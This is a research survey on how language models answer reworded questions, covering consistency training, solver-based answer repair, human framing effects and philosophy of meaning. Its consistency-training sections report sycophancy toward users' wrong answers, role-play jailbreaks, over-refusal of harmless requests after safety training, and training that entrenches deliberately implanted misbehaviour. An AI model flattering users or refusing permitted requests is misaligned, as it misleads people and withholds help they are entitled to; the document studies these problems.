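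An experiment on paraphrases could start with a fact that a model gets right in one wording and wrong in another. Researchers would replace only the component of the failing wording's activations along the truth direction with its value from the successful wording. If this corrects the answer, the failing wording had shifted a representation that the model uses. If the component was the same for both wordings, the fault would lie in a later step or in a part of the activations that the probe doesn't measure.

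## Training and correcting models to answer consistently

A model trained to answer equivalent inputs consistently may learn a general relation or only particular rewrites, and researchers can check which by testing it on rewrites left out of training. Suppose a model is trained to answer consistently when a conditional becomes its contrapositive. If it also becomes more consistent on rewrites that use De Morgan's laws, it has probably learned something general about logical equivalence. If it improves only on contrapositives, it has learned only that rewrite. Training on paraphrases can be tested similarly, with new questions and new kinds of rewording.

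Training a model to answer consistently often helps with new questions. ParaRel's consistency loss improved BERT's agreement on relations outside its training set, and Wu and colleagues' left-to-right model could compare new sentences in an artificial language. There is much less evidence that training on one kind of equivalence helps with another, and the study that comes closest to showing this relies partly on a separate program.

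### Fine-tuning on paraphrased questions

The most direct method trains a model on several wordings of a question that share a correct answer. *RoParQ* applies it to multiple-choice questions in three steps:

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each paraphrase every question, which gives three wordings.
2. Llama-3.1-8B answers each wording with the options in eight different orders. A question enters the dataset only if the model gets all eight right for one or two of the wordings, but not for all three or none.
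3. The training examples tell a model to restate the question, write a paraphrase, check that the same option is still correct, and then answer.

Three small models trained on about 7,200 of these questions and then answered new ones from the same sources. The table shows the average standard deviation of accuracy across wordings, in percentage points, converted from the paper's logarithmic score. A smaller standard deviation means more consistent accuracy.

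| Model and subject | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Spread before | Spread after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge | 78.1% | 79.8% | 22.0 | 16.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 73.8% | 68.5% | 26.4 | 20.1 |
| Mistral-7B, general knowledge | 69.7% | 73.5% | 15.8 | 13.8 |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 34.4% | 40.5% | 15.1 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, general knowledge | 80.2% | 82.1% | 13.9 | 13.2 |
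| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 94.2% | 95.1% | 4.5 | 3.5 |

The spread fell in five of the six rows, by far the most for Llama. But the dataset consists of questions that Llama had answered inconsistently, so almost any change to Llama would probably make it look more consistent on them. Mistral, a model of similar size, had about the same spread on general knowledge before training as Llama did afterwards. The much smaller improvements in Mistral and Qwen are a better measure of what the training achieved.

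Even those improvements may come partly from the prompt. The trained models were told to paraphrase the question before answering, while the untrained models received an ordinary prompt. Giving both groups the same prompt would separate the effect of the training from that of the prompt. The same two models wrote the paraphrases for both training and testing, so it is unclear whether the training helps with other kinds of rewording.

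### Penalizing different responses to paired prompts

Ordinary fine-tuning scores each answer separately. A consistency penalty scores answers to related inputs together. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a general form that covers many earlier methods:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[\phi(x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2)\right]$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and $\mathcal{L}$ is an ordinary training objective, such as a reward for correct answers. The function $\phi$ is 0 if the answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ fit the relation between the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, and −1 if they don't. Answers to paraphrases should match, and verdicts on two contradictory statements should contradict each other. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much consistency counts.

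Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested two such methods on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025). They paired each plain question with a version in which the user favours a wrong answer, for example by adding "I like answer A, but what do you think?" The user's opinion shouldn't change the answer to a factual question, even though the second version isn't a paraphrase of the first.

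Their output method records the model's own response to the plain question and trains the model to give the same response when the opinion is present. Their activation method instead penalizes differences inside the model:

$$\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\left[\left\lVert h_{\theta,t,l}(p_{\text{opinion}}) - h_{\theta_0,t,l}(p_{\text{plain}})\right\rVert^2\right]$$

where $h_{\theta,t,l}(p)$ is the list of activations for prompt $p$ at token $t$ and layer $l$, and $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights. The average covers only the run of identical tokens at the end of both prompts.

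Both methods use fixed targets from the original model, and these targets differ from question to question, so a model can't do well in training by giving the same response to everything.

The table gives the share of MMLU questions on which each model avoided the user's wrong suggestion, followed by its accuracy on the plain questions.

| Model | Original | Output method | Activation method |
|---|---|---|---|
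| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% / 61.0% | 61.7% / 61.6% | 64.0% / 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% / 76.9% | 80.0% / 78.7% | 82.4% / 77.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% / 65.9% | 74.0% / 66.0% | 73.3% / 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% / 81.4% | 79.5% / 82.3% | 80.1% / 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% / 90.3% | 89.2% / 89.1% | 86.7% / 87.8% |

The four Gemma models improved by about 10 to 15 points, mostly with no loss of accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained little, and the activation method lowered its accuracy by 2.5 points. The training questions came from other benchmarks, so the effect carried over to new questions. But both training and testing used opinions about the answer, so the results don't show that the models would become more consistent across paraphrases.

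A model can learn to answer two prompts alike without representing them more similarly. In Gemma 3 4B, the output method brought the responses to paired prompts closer together while the activations for those prompts moved further apart. Activations still affect sycophancy. In Gemma 2 2B, copying activations from the plain prompt into the model as it read the version with the opinion raised the share of suggestions the model avoided from 49% to 86%.

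### Consistently wrong, or the same answer to everything

The main objection to training for consistency is that a model can be consistent without being right. Before training, Mistral-7B answered only 34.4% of *RoParQ*'s mathematics questions correctly and Llama-3.1-8B answered 73.8%, yet Mistral's accuracy varied less across wordings. After training, Llama became more consistent in mathematics but lost five percentage points of accuracy.

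Rewarding agreement alone also favours a model that gives every input the same answer. Pres and colleagues therefore want an ordinary training objective alongside the penalty, and they warn that a model might avoid contradictions by becoming too cautious. Accuracy still needs checking after negated pairs are added, because a model can answer "cannot be determined" to both a statement and its negation without contradicting itself.

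*RoParQ* checks accuracy but has no pairs in which a small change of wording should change the answer. Irpan and colleagues come closer to such a test in a second experiment, which trained models to refuse harmful requests disguised, for instance, as role-play. With the output method, Gemini 2.5 Flash complied with 2.9% of disguised harmful requests on one test, down from 67.8%. However, it also became worse at telling some harmless requests from harmful ones. On a set of 105 harmless requests that look harmful, it answered 73.1%, down from 98.1%. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless examples to the training data would reduce this problem.

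Training a model on its own responses can also reinforce its mistakes. For harmful requests, Irpan and colleagues kept only prompts whose plain form the model had already refused. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested several such methods on models that researchers had trained to misbehave. Consistency training reduced some failures but made sycophancy worse. The effect depends on which behaviour stays the same when a method varies the prompt. If every version of a prompt contains the same user opinion, a model can be consistent by agreeing with it every time. In Irpan and colleagues' pairs, only one prompt contains the opinion, which probably explains why their training reduced sycophancy.

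### Reconciling answers with a solver

A third approach leaves the model unchanged and corrects its answers afterwards. *Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) uses a solver, a program that searches for the way to make a set of statements obey a set of rules with the lowest total penalty. The language model supplies most of the rules, whereas an earlier system, BeliefBank, needed people to write them. ConsistencyBench includes a similar, more recent repair method.

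The procedure has four steps:

1. The system turns each possible answer into a statement.
2. The model gives reasons that would imply each statement, then reasons for those reasons.
3. The model judges whether each statement, its negation and each proposed inference is true, and the system records its confidence.
4. The solver chooses the set of true and false labels with the lowest total cost.

The cost is

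$$\sum_{s \,\in\, \text{changed}} c_s + \sum_{r \,\in\, \text{broken}} c_r$$

where $c_s$ is the model's confidence in a judgment that the solver reverses, and $c_r$ is the weight of a rule that the solver breaks.

The correct answer to one question in the paper is that heating ice leaves a puddle. The model denied both that heating ice will leave a puddle and that it will not. It also accepted that heating ice melts it and that melting ice produces a puddle. Its first denial is therefore inconsistent both with its second denial and with the two statements it accepted.

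Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model's confidence in denying the puddle is 0.6 and every other judgment and rule has a weight of 0.9. Reversing the denial resolves both conflicts for a penalty of 0.6. Keeping it means giving up something else in each conflict, for a total penalty of at least 1.8. The solver therefore reverses the denial, as it did in the paper, and the system answers correctly.

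Across three sets of questions, consistency rose by 8 to 11 points and overall accuracy did not fall. The rise in consistency is unsurprising because the solver searches directly for labels with fewer conflicts. Accuracy is the more informative result. Kassner and colleagues don't claim that it generally improved, so the solver may have introduced about as many errors as it corrected.

Giving every statement the same label violates the solver's constraints, because the system includes the negation of each statement and a soft constraint that exactly one of the two is true. But the solver has no access to the facts. In another example, the model's answers were that both giraffes and spiders give birth to live young, with higher confidence for spiders. The solver corrected the answer about spiders using the model's other answers. If the model had also given high confidence to spiders being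 mammals, the solver could have kept the wrong answer.

### Training on if-then rules and testing other laws

The most direct test of whether training extends to new logical laws comes from Liu, Dong and colleagues' *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* (October 2026). They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B on 1,500 artificial reasoning problems whose rules all had an if-then form. They then tested the models on 900 new problems and on versions that rewrote the rules using laws absent from the training data: double negation, De Morgan's laws and material implication, which turns "if P, then Q" into "not P, or Q". A fourth version mixed the laws.

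LoGIST gives the model the text of each problem along with a decision diagram, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions that ends in "true" or "false". "If the alarm is on, the door is locked" and its contrapositive have the same diagram. The first question is whether the alarm is on and, if it is, the second is whether the door is locked. The diagram ends in "false" only if the alarm is on and the door is unlocked. With the questions in a fixed order, logically equivalent rules always produce the same diagram. A separate network converts the diagram into a list of numbers, which the language model can use at several layers.

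The table shows Llama's results without and with the diagrams. PPO and GRPO are forms of reinforcement learning that reward only a correct final answer. The figures for rewritten problems are averages over the four versions.

| Training | Answers changed by rewriting | Accuracy, if-then problems | Accuracy, rewritten problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions | 20% → 16% | 68.3% → 69.3% | 62.0% → 63.8% |
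| PPO | 31% → 15% | 71.0% → 70.8% | 61.1% → 65.0% |
| GRPO | 36% → 20% | 70.2% → 73.0% | 61.2% → 65.8% |

Ordinary training on if-then rules left a clear gap between familiar and unfamiliar forms. The diagrams reduced the number of changed answers for every law but improved accuracy much less. Under PPO, the share of problems that Llama got right in both forms rose by at most about 10 points. Unless switches between two wrong answers became more common, the share with the same wrong answer in both forms rose by at least about 6 points, so some of the added consistency came from repeating the same error.

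The program that builds the diagrams already treats equivalent rules as identical, so the language model receives the same extra information for both versions of a problem. The model's ability to use that information carried over to the untrained laws, but the results don't show that it learned the laws themselves. Using the information still required suitable training, since describing the diagram in the prompt barely changed accuracy on the mixed problems and raised the share of changed answers from 19.0% to 21.3%.

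These diagrams came from exact logical formulas, which ordinary text doesn't provide. Liu and colleagues therefore had the original Llama translate the English problems into formulas, and about 74% of its translations had the right structure. With diagrams made from these translations, the GRPO-trained model scored 65.6% on the mixed problems, compared with 66.8% with diagrams from the exact formulas and 62.7% without diagrams.

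The diagrams raised accuracy by 1.0 to 4.2 points in all ten comparisons on two established benchmarks, including FOLIO, which experts wrote in natural language. But the language models had trained separately on each benchmark, and the study didn't measure whether rewriting the problems changed the answers. The results suggest that the diagrams help with natural text, but not that training on if-then rules makes a model consistent on such text.

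Liu and colleagues also tested three larger models without training them: o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-Next-80B. On the mixed problems, 21% to 38% of their answers changed, about 20 percentage points more than between repeated runs of the original problems. Listing the laws in the prompt raised Gemini's accuracy from 67.7% to 70.4% and lowered Qwen's from 66.9% to 66.1%. In Gu and Chen's test, by contrast, higher reasoning effort made GPT-5.4 more consistent outside the quantifier category.

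Some of the rewritten rules are ambiguous, which may explain part of the inconsistency. One begins "It is not the case that Aurora collects videodisks or appreciates film history" and then adds, after another "or", that she contributes to film preservation. The "not" should cover only the first two activities, but a reader could easily apply it to all three and reach a different conclusion.

### Consistency without an answer key

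Many philosophical questions have no agreed answer to train on. People can still agree that two wordings deserve the same answer, so Oesterheld suggests that consistency might serve as a reward for philosophical competence. In a preliminary experiment, he tested whether models that rate philosophical and other conceptual critiques more consistently also rank them better. He used 398 slightly reworded critiques and took 20 to 40 ratings of each wording.

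For each pair of wordings, his measure of inconsistency is

$$\frac{(\bar{x} - \bar{y})^2 - (s_x^2 + s_y^2)/n}{V}$$

where $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the average ratings of the two wordings, $s_x^2$ and $s_y^2$ are the variances of the repeated ratings, and $n$ is the number of ratings per wording. Subtracting the second term corrects for random variation between runs. $V$ is the variance of the model's ratings across the whole dataset. Dividing by it prevents a model from looking consistent merely because it rates everything alike. The correction isn't perfect, since a model can increase $V$ by giving more extreme ratings without judging the critiques any better.

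The table shows the correlation between inconsistency and errors in ranking the critiques. A positive value means that more consistent models or prompts tended to rank critiques better.

| Comparison | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Different models, one outlier removed | 0.38 | 0.030 |
| Different models, outlier included | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5 Nano, 116 combinations of prompt and temperature | 0.24 | 0.0095 |
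| Claude Haiku 3, 105 combinations | 0.03 | 0.78 |

The comparison between models is hard to interpret because models that are stronger overall may be better at both tasks. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model, was also among the most consistent. The GPT-5 Nano result avoids the problem of differing model strength because only the prompt and temperature varied, but a correlation of 0.24 means consistency accounts for only about 6% of the variation in ranking errors. The Haiku 3 result does not confirm this correlation.

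Oesterheld didn't train any model to be more consistent. Choosing among random prompts is at best a crude substitute for training, which would optimize the consistency measure much more strongly. A trained model could learn to ignore small changes of wording without reasoning any better about the critiques.

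## How people respond to equivalent wordings

People also change their answers when only the wording of a question changes. If they can do this while understanding both versions, inconsistency can't by itself prove that a language model lacks understanding. But it is still evidence about a model if it occurs on questions where people would rarely change their answers. The best evidence about people concerns risky choices and political opinions, whereas most tests of models cover facts or logic.

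### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between two programs described in terms of lives saved, and another group of 155 chose between the same programs described in terms of deaths.

| Wording | Certain option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved (72% chose this) | 1/3 chance that 600 will be saved, 2/3 chance that nobody will (28%) |
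| Deaths | 400 people will die (22%) | 1/3 chance that nobody will die, 2/3 chance that 600 will (78%) |

Every option saves 200 people on average, so a student could reasonably prefer either program. The 50-point difference between the groups is harder to justify, because if the groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the students would have chosen differently under the other wording.

Tversky and Kahneman explain the difference with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. A gamble with outcomes $x$ and $y$ and probabilities $p$ and $q$ has the value

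$$\pi(p)\,v(x) + \pi(q)\,v(y)$$

where $v$ is the subjective value of an outcome and $\pi$ is the weight a person gives to its probability. Each further life adds less to $v$ than the one before, for gains and losses alike.

For example, let $v$ be the square root of the number of lives, with a minus sign for losses, and let the weights equal the probabilities. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth about 14.1 and the gamble about 8.2, so the certain option has the higher value. Losing 400 people for certain is worth −20 and the gamble about −16.3, so the gamble has the higher value. Someone could therefore understand both descriptions fully and still make a different choice under each.

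### Are the two versions equivalent?

"200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, so a reader could take it to mean at least 200, and take "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. The certain option may then be better than the gamble in the first version and worse in the second. In that case it would be sensible to change one's choice, although Tversky and Kahneman call the two problems "effectively identical".

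A speaker's choice between equivalent wordings can also convey information. A doctor who says that 90% of patients survive an operation may seem to recommend it, while one who says that 10% die may seem to advise against it.

Some human inconsistencies are hard to justify. In one problem, Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two decisions about money, and 73% chose a pair of options that gave a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the pair that gave a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better in every case. When the researchers added up the outcomes and offered the two combinations directly to 86 other people, all of them chose the better one. The first group apparently hadn't combined the two decisions, although the arithmetic was easy.

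### Forbidding and not allowing

In 1941 Donald Rugg asked one group of Americans whether the country should allow public speeches against democracy, and another group whether it should forbid them. *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions* (Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh, 2013) reports that answering "no" to forbidding the speeches was 21 percentage points more common than answering "yes" to allowing them. Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask* quotes Rugg's explanation that "forbid" made the threat to civil liberties more apparent.

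Later studies found that the effect was large on average but varied widely, and a few found the opposite. With other pairs of words, people more often lean toward "yes". Kamoen and colleagues ran twelve experiments in which Dutch readers rated texts using 13 pairs of opposites, such as "personal" and "impersonal". For five pairs, readers were generally more willing to reject the negative word than to accept the positive one. The difference for "personal" averaged 0.59 points on a roughly seven-point scale, less than the standard deviation of 0.81 between studies. Researchers can therefore only partly predict how wording will affect people's answers, even when they reuse the same words.

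"Allow" and "forbid" may not be exact opposites in these questions. To some people, "allowing" a speech may sound like approving of it, so they could consistently oppose both a ban and official permission. *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* reports experiments in which people had similar attitudes under both wordings but translated them into answers differently.

### Negation is hard for people too

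In laboratory experiments since the 1960s, people have usually been slower and less accurate at judging negative sentences than affirmative ones. They also find it harder to reason backwards through a conditional, from "not Q" to "not P", than forwards from P to Q. CRTBench's contrapositive questions require much the same backward step.

Ettinger's sentence "A robin is not a tree" comes from a 1983 experiment that recorded electrical activity in readers' brains. An unexpected word normally produces a stronger response about 400 milliseconds after it appears. "Tree" produced a stronger response than "bird" with or without "not" in the sentence, much as BERT gave "bird" the higher probability in both cases. Readers could still judge the sentences correctly afterwards. With the more natural sentences in Ettinger's second set, readers' early responses did reflect whether the sentence was true,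 and BERT-large also did well.

These findings make some of the models' trouble with negation less surprising, but they don't show whether negation reduces models' accuracy more than people's. Gu and Chen claim that it does, but no human scores support the claim. Response times wouldn't show this either, because a person who needs an extra second may still get every answer right.

### Survey questions for models

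In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether models share the wording effects known from surveys. They altered questions from a US opinion survey and had nine models, all variants of Llama 2 or GPT-3.5, answer each version 50 times. Five kinds of change were known to affect people's answers, including adding leading phrases, switching between "allow" and "forbid", and reversing the order of options. Three kinds of misspelling, which were not expected to affect people's answers, served as controls.

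None of the nine models reproduced all five human effects, and misspellings significantly changed every model's answers. Chat models trained on human feedback generally reacted less than their pretrained versions to the changes that affect people, but they reacted more to misspellings in 23 of the 29 comparisons where both versions showed a significant effect. People are easier to sway when unsure of their opinions, but seven of the nine models showed no such relation.

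The human evidence in this comparison is weak because Tjuatja and colleagues relied on earlier studies instead of collecting new answers from people. For misspellings, they cite research on how people recognize scrambled words, which isn't evidence about how people answer survey questions. One altered question asks whether citizens "sluhod be aewolld" to fly drones, and some respondents might well misread it or give up.

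Some of the other changes did more than reword the question. In the printed example of the allow/forbid contrast, one version of the question is whether voting is a privilege that the state can limit, and the other is whether it is a fundamental right. Changing only one verb would have been a cleaner test. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also criticizes the leading questions, because the negative form "wouldn't you agree" has its own effect on people. It cites an estimate of about 10% for the ordinary human tendency to agree with whatever claim a question contains.

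### Gains and losses

Describing a risky choice by its losses makes both people and many chat models more likely to choose the gamble. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, gave six models four problems modelled on the disease problem. These concerned an outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire, each worded both as gains and as losses. In some runs, the models could first read up to four cards with further details about the options. The table shows how often each model chose the certain option without cards, and the gap between the two wordings with and without cards. The gaps were calculated before rounding.

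| Model | Certain option, gain wording | Certain option, loss wording | Gap without cards | Gap with up to four cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 points | 4 points |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 points | 6 points |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 points | 10 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 points | 7 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 points | 32 points |
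| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 points | 66 points |

The study also included 198 students. When they opened at most one card, they chose the certain option 69% of the time under gain wording and 49% under loss wording. That gap looks smaller than the models' gaps, but the students always read the outbreak and fund problems in gain wording and the storm and wildfire problems, which came later in the survey, in loss wording. Topic, order and fatigue could all have contributed to the gap.

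Most of the cards gave reasons to avoid the gamble, so the smaller gaps with cards don't show that the models became less sensitive to wording. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, almost all of the remaining gap came from the outbreak described as 400 deaths. The "at least" reading can't fully explain this, because the other three problems omit the same information. The models may have reacted to the mention of deaths, or to the problem's resemblance to a famous experiment.

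*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) found that loss wording also changed the recommendation in 32% of 6,644 matched sets of prompts given to seven models. In 92% of those changes, the advice moved from "yes" to "uncertain" or from "uncertain" to "no".

Describing outcomes as losses usually makes people more willing to gamble, but it can have the opposite effect on a model. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns a choice along with probabilities for the options. In an edited version of the task, Jev chose the certain option all 1,000 times, but loss wording lowered the probability it gave to the gamble by about 11 points on average.

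### Changes that mainly affect models

People and models differ more clearly on yes-or-no questions about moral dilemmas. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, found that most models tended to answer "no" however the question was phrased. Such a model might say "no" both when asked whether to stop a treatment and when asked whether to continue it. Neither GPT-4o nor the 490 people in the second study showed this tendency. This is one of the few direct comparisons in which models, but not people, tended not to reverse their answer when the rewording required it.

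Cheung and colleagues also found that models favoured inaction over action more strongly than people did. *OMIT the Action* (2026) points out that the evidence for this difference comes from only 13 paired stories and a few model families.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' moral judgements. They conclude that earlier findings about how closely models agree with people on moral questions no longer hold. Such a change would probably have little effect on people, but this is an expectation rather than a measured result.

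### Reasoning models and the averaging of people

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) presented gambles to 20 models and 360 people. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 were sensitive to the order of the options and to whether the gambles involved gains or losses. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 were sensitive to neither, and people were closer to the reasoning models in both respects. Comparisons between related open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning causes the difference between the two kinds of model.

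The result for gains and losses may not be about rewording at all. If $p_{\text{gain}}$ and $p_{\text{loss}}$ are the shares of choices that go to the same option in the two versions, the measure of consistency is

$$1 - \text{average of } \left|\,p_{\text{gain}} - (1 - p_{\text{loss}})\,\right|$$

The study's formula gives a perfect score when the choice reverses between the two versions. Reversing is correct if the second version changes a 70% chance of winning $100 into a 70% chance of losing $100, because someone who would take the first gamble should avoid the second. In the disease problem, however, both versions describe the same outcomes, so a consistent person should make the same choice in each. The formula therefore suggests that the study changed gains into losses instead of rewording the same outcomes, which makes it weak evidence that reasoning models stay consistent when a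 problem is reworded.

Averaging can also make people look more consistent than they are. Ge and colleagues treated the 360 participants as a single source of answers. If 20% of people switched from the first option to the second when the order changed, and another 20% switched the other way, the averages would stay the same and the group would look perfectly consistent. When a single model nearly always gives the same answer to a given prompt, its changes can't cancel out in this way.

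### Shifts in a group and flips on one question

In the disease problem, choices across a population shift in the direction that prospect theory predicts. Each group saw only one version, so the results can't show which students would have chosen differently under the other wording. In most paraphrase tests of models, by contrast, the average hardly changes while individual answers flip unpredictably in both directions. A theory of human framing doesn't explain why a model names the right TV network after "premiered on" and the wrong one after "first aired on".

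Models show both patterns, sometimes in the same experiment. Chandramouli and Gernand also reworded their problems without changing gains to losses. Without cards, the direction of the framing effect was fairly predictable, but the gap between gain and loss wording varied across these versions by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), a logically equivalent change to the prompt raised the share of responses choosing one option from 4.3% to 68.8%, a larger shift than among Tversky and Kahneman's students.

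### Preferences and facts

The comparison with people is most persuasive for preferences. Someone can reasonably prefer either disease program, and a slight change in emphasis may tip a close decision, whereas a question about the capital of Australia has only one right answer. If a model gambles more when a problem mentions deaths, that is no better evidence of a lack of understanding than the same behaviour in a student.

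Framing can also cause systematic errors on factual questions. *More or Less Wrong* (2025) tested models on simple numerical comparisons, where the correct answer was "more", "less" or "equal", and found that the framing of the problem pushed them toward errors in a particular direction. Framing also affects people's preferences, but that doesn't excuse these errors, because each comparison has one correct answer.

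The main tests of models on ordinary factual paraphrases have no matching human scores. People who know that Canberra is the capital of Australia will probably say so in response to any clear wording of the question, but people who half-know a fact may guess differently each time, as models do. Some of the multiple-choice questions on which models changed their answers may involve such half-known facts.

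Tjuatja and colleagues describe a mistaken assumption about how people respond to instructions. Webson and Pavlick found that models performed surprisingly well with irrelevant or misleading instructions and assumed that people would not, but a follow-up study with people disproved this.

A fair comparison of people and models would give both the same questions in the same wordings. Each person would answer two versions several weeks apart, so that they relied less on memory of their first answer. Researchers would repeat some questions word for word to measure how often people change their answers even without rewording. They could then compare how many extra changes rewording caused in people and in models, separating facts each person clearly knew from facts they guessed.

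## What the results imply about the grain of meaning

Sceptics often treat inconsistency as evidence that language models don't understand what they read. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe the reasoning: if a slight change of phrasing makes a model fail, its earlier success probably came from familiarity with the task. Applied to meaning, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

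1. Two inputs mean the same.
2. A system that tracks meaning gives the same answer to inputs that mean the same.
3. The model gives these inputs different answers.
4. So the model doesn't track meaning.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. Premise 3 is the easiest to establish, given a repeat-run control and a check for meaning drift. But when two answers are nearly tied, a flip may reflect only a tiny change in the model's confidence.

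Premises 1 and 2 are each plausible on some understanding of "mean the same", but it is harder to find a single understanding on which both are true.

### Do the inputs mean the same?

Suppose two inputs mean the same when they have the same intension. Premise 1 is then easy to satisfy, because contrapositives and double negations have the same intension as the original sentences. But premise 2 becomes false. Mathematical truths hold in every possible situation, so by this standard "2 + 2 = 4" means the same as Fermat's Last Theorem, which took centuries to prove. Someone can understand both and accept only the first.

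Theories that define belief in terms of possible situations have the same problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses as the problem of logical omniscience. If believing something only meant ruling out the situations where it is false, people would believe everything that follows from their beliefs, and nobody does.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, unintentionally show how hard this standard is to apply. They say it would be hard to make sense of a model with very different beliefs about "Seven is larger than two" and "Two is smaller than or equal to seven". These sentences have the same intension, but only because all arithmetical truths do. If people's ages replace the numbers, one sentence can be true and the other false. For example, if Ann and Bo are both 30, Bo's age is smaller than or equal to Ann's, but Ann's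 is not larger than Bo's.

A finer standard of synonymy supports premise 2 but undermines premise 1. Nelson Goodman argued in *On Likeness of Meaning* (1949) that no two words mean exactly the same. On his account, "a woodchuck that is not a whistle-pig" is a woodchuck-description, even though nothing fits it, but it isn't a whistle-pig-description. So even these two names for the same animal differ in some of their uses. If premise 1 required exact synonymy, hardly any test would satisfy it.

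A workable standard between the two could count questions as equivalent if they have the same correct answer in every situation and anyone who understands them can see this without working anything out. This standard is a proposal, and the tests don't use it. "Which network did *Seinfeld* premiere on?" and "Which network first aired *Seinfeld*?" meet it. Two questions that differ only in saying "woodchuck" or "whistle-pig" meet it only for someone who knows both words, and many people would have to stop and think to see that a statement and its contrapositive are equivalent. The argument from inconsistency is therefore strongest for ordinary paraphrases and weaker for name swaps and logical rewrites.

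### Having information and using it

Premise 2 can fail even for a good paraphrase, because a system can have information that it doesn't use. Millière and Buckner use grammatical number to illustrate the difference between having information and using it.

Given "The keys to the cabinet ...", a probe might show that a model's activations encode a plural subject. Researchers can test whether the model uses this by erasing the information about number and seeing whether the model stops predicting "are". When a model wrongly predicts "is", they can check whether its activations encoded a singular subject and whether correcting them corrects the verb. If both are true, the model misrepresented the subject, but if the activations correctly encoded a plural, the error arose later in the computation.

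"Tracks meaning" can refer to carrying information about meaning or to using it. If carrying the information is enough, premise 2 is false. New probes could still separate true from false negated statements when the model's own answers had become less accurate, so different answers don't show that the information is missing.

If tracking also requires use, premise 2 is more plausible, but the argument proves less. A flip shows that something besides the question's content affected that answer, not that the content had no effect. A model's answers can still track content despite other influences, just as a thermometer that reads two degrees too high in sunlight still tracks temperature.

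A fairer test compares how often a model's answers change when the meaning changes and when only the wording does. BERT-large does badly by this standard, since it changed its top answer in 55% of cases when "not" was added and in 39% of pairs when only the wording differed. Among newer models, GPT-5.6 Luna kept its original answer to 52% of negated questions, while GPT-5 got only 6% to 10% of questions wrong after a paraphrase selected to cause errors. The two models and their tests differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that newer models may fail more often by missing a change of meaning than by reacting to a change of wording.

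### Why a perfect text predictor responds to wording

Premise 2 has a further problem when the system's task is to predict text. What follows a sentence depends on who wrote it, where and in what style, and the wording provides evidence about all of these. If $x$ is a question, $a$ an answer and $s$ a possible source, then

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_s P(s \mid x)\, P(a \mid s, x)$$

In an invented example, the correct answer follows a question 95% of the time in reference works and 40% of the time in joke forums. If 90% of one wording's occurrences are in reference works and the rest in joke forums, the correct answer follows it with probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.4 ≈ 0.90. For another wording, with only 10% of its occurrences in reference works, the probability is 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.4 ≈ 0.46. If the other 54% all goes to one popular misconception, a perfect predictor with greedy decoding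 answers the first wording correctly and the second incorrectly.

A language model can predict text better by giving different probabilities after two wordings of the same question, so the difference doesn't show that it misunderstood either one. It is reasonable to require consistency only from a system meant to answer correctly, and only in the answer itself. The rest of the reply can vary, since a child may need simpler language than a scientist.

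The argument doesn't justify every flip. It is hard to see why text would name the wrong network more often after "premiered on" than after "first aired on". The argument is also about what pretraining rewards, which doesn't settle what a trained model computes. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for inferring that a model does nothing but predict tokens from the fact that its pretraining rewarded prediction.

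Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, reach a similar conclusion about norms of rationality. They distinguish an irrational person, who violates such norms, from a toaster, to which the norms don't apply. On their account, a pretrained model is like the toaster because its internal states serve to match its training text, which contradicts itself. If later training rewards truthfulness, the aim of those states becomes truth. Since the world contains no contradictions, the model should then avoid them too.

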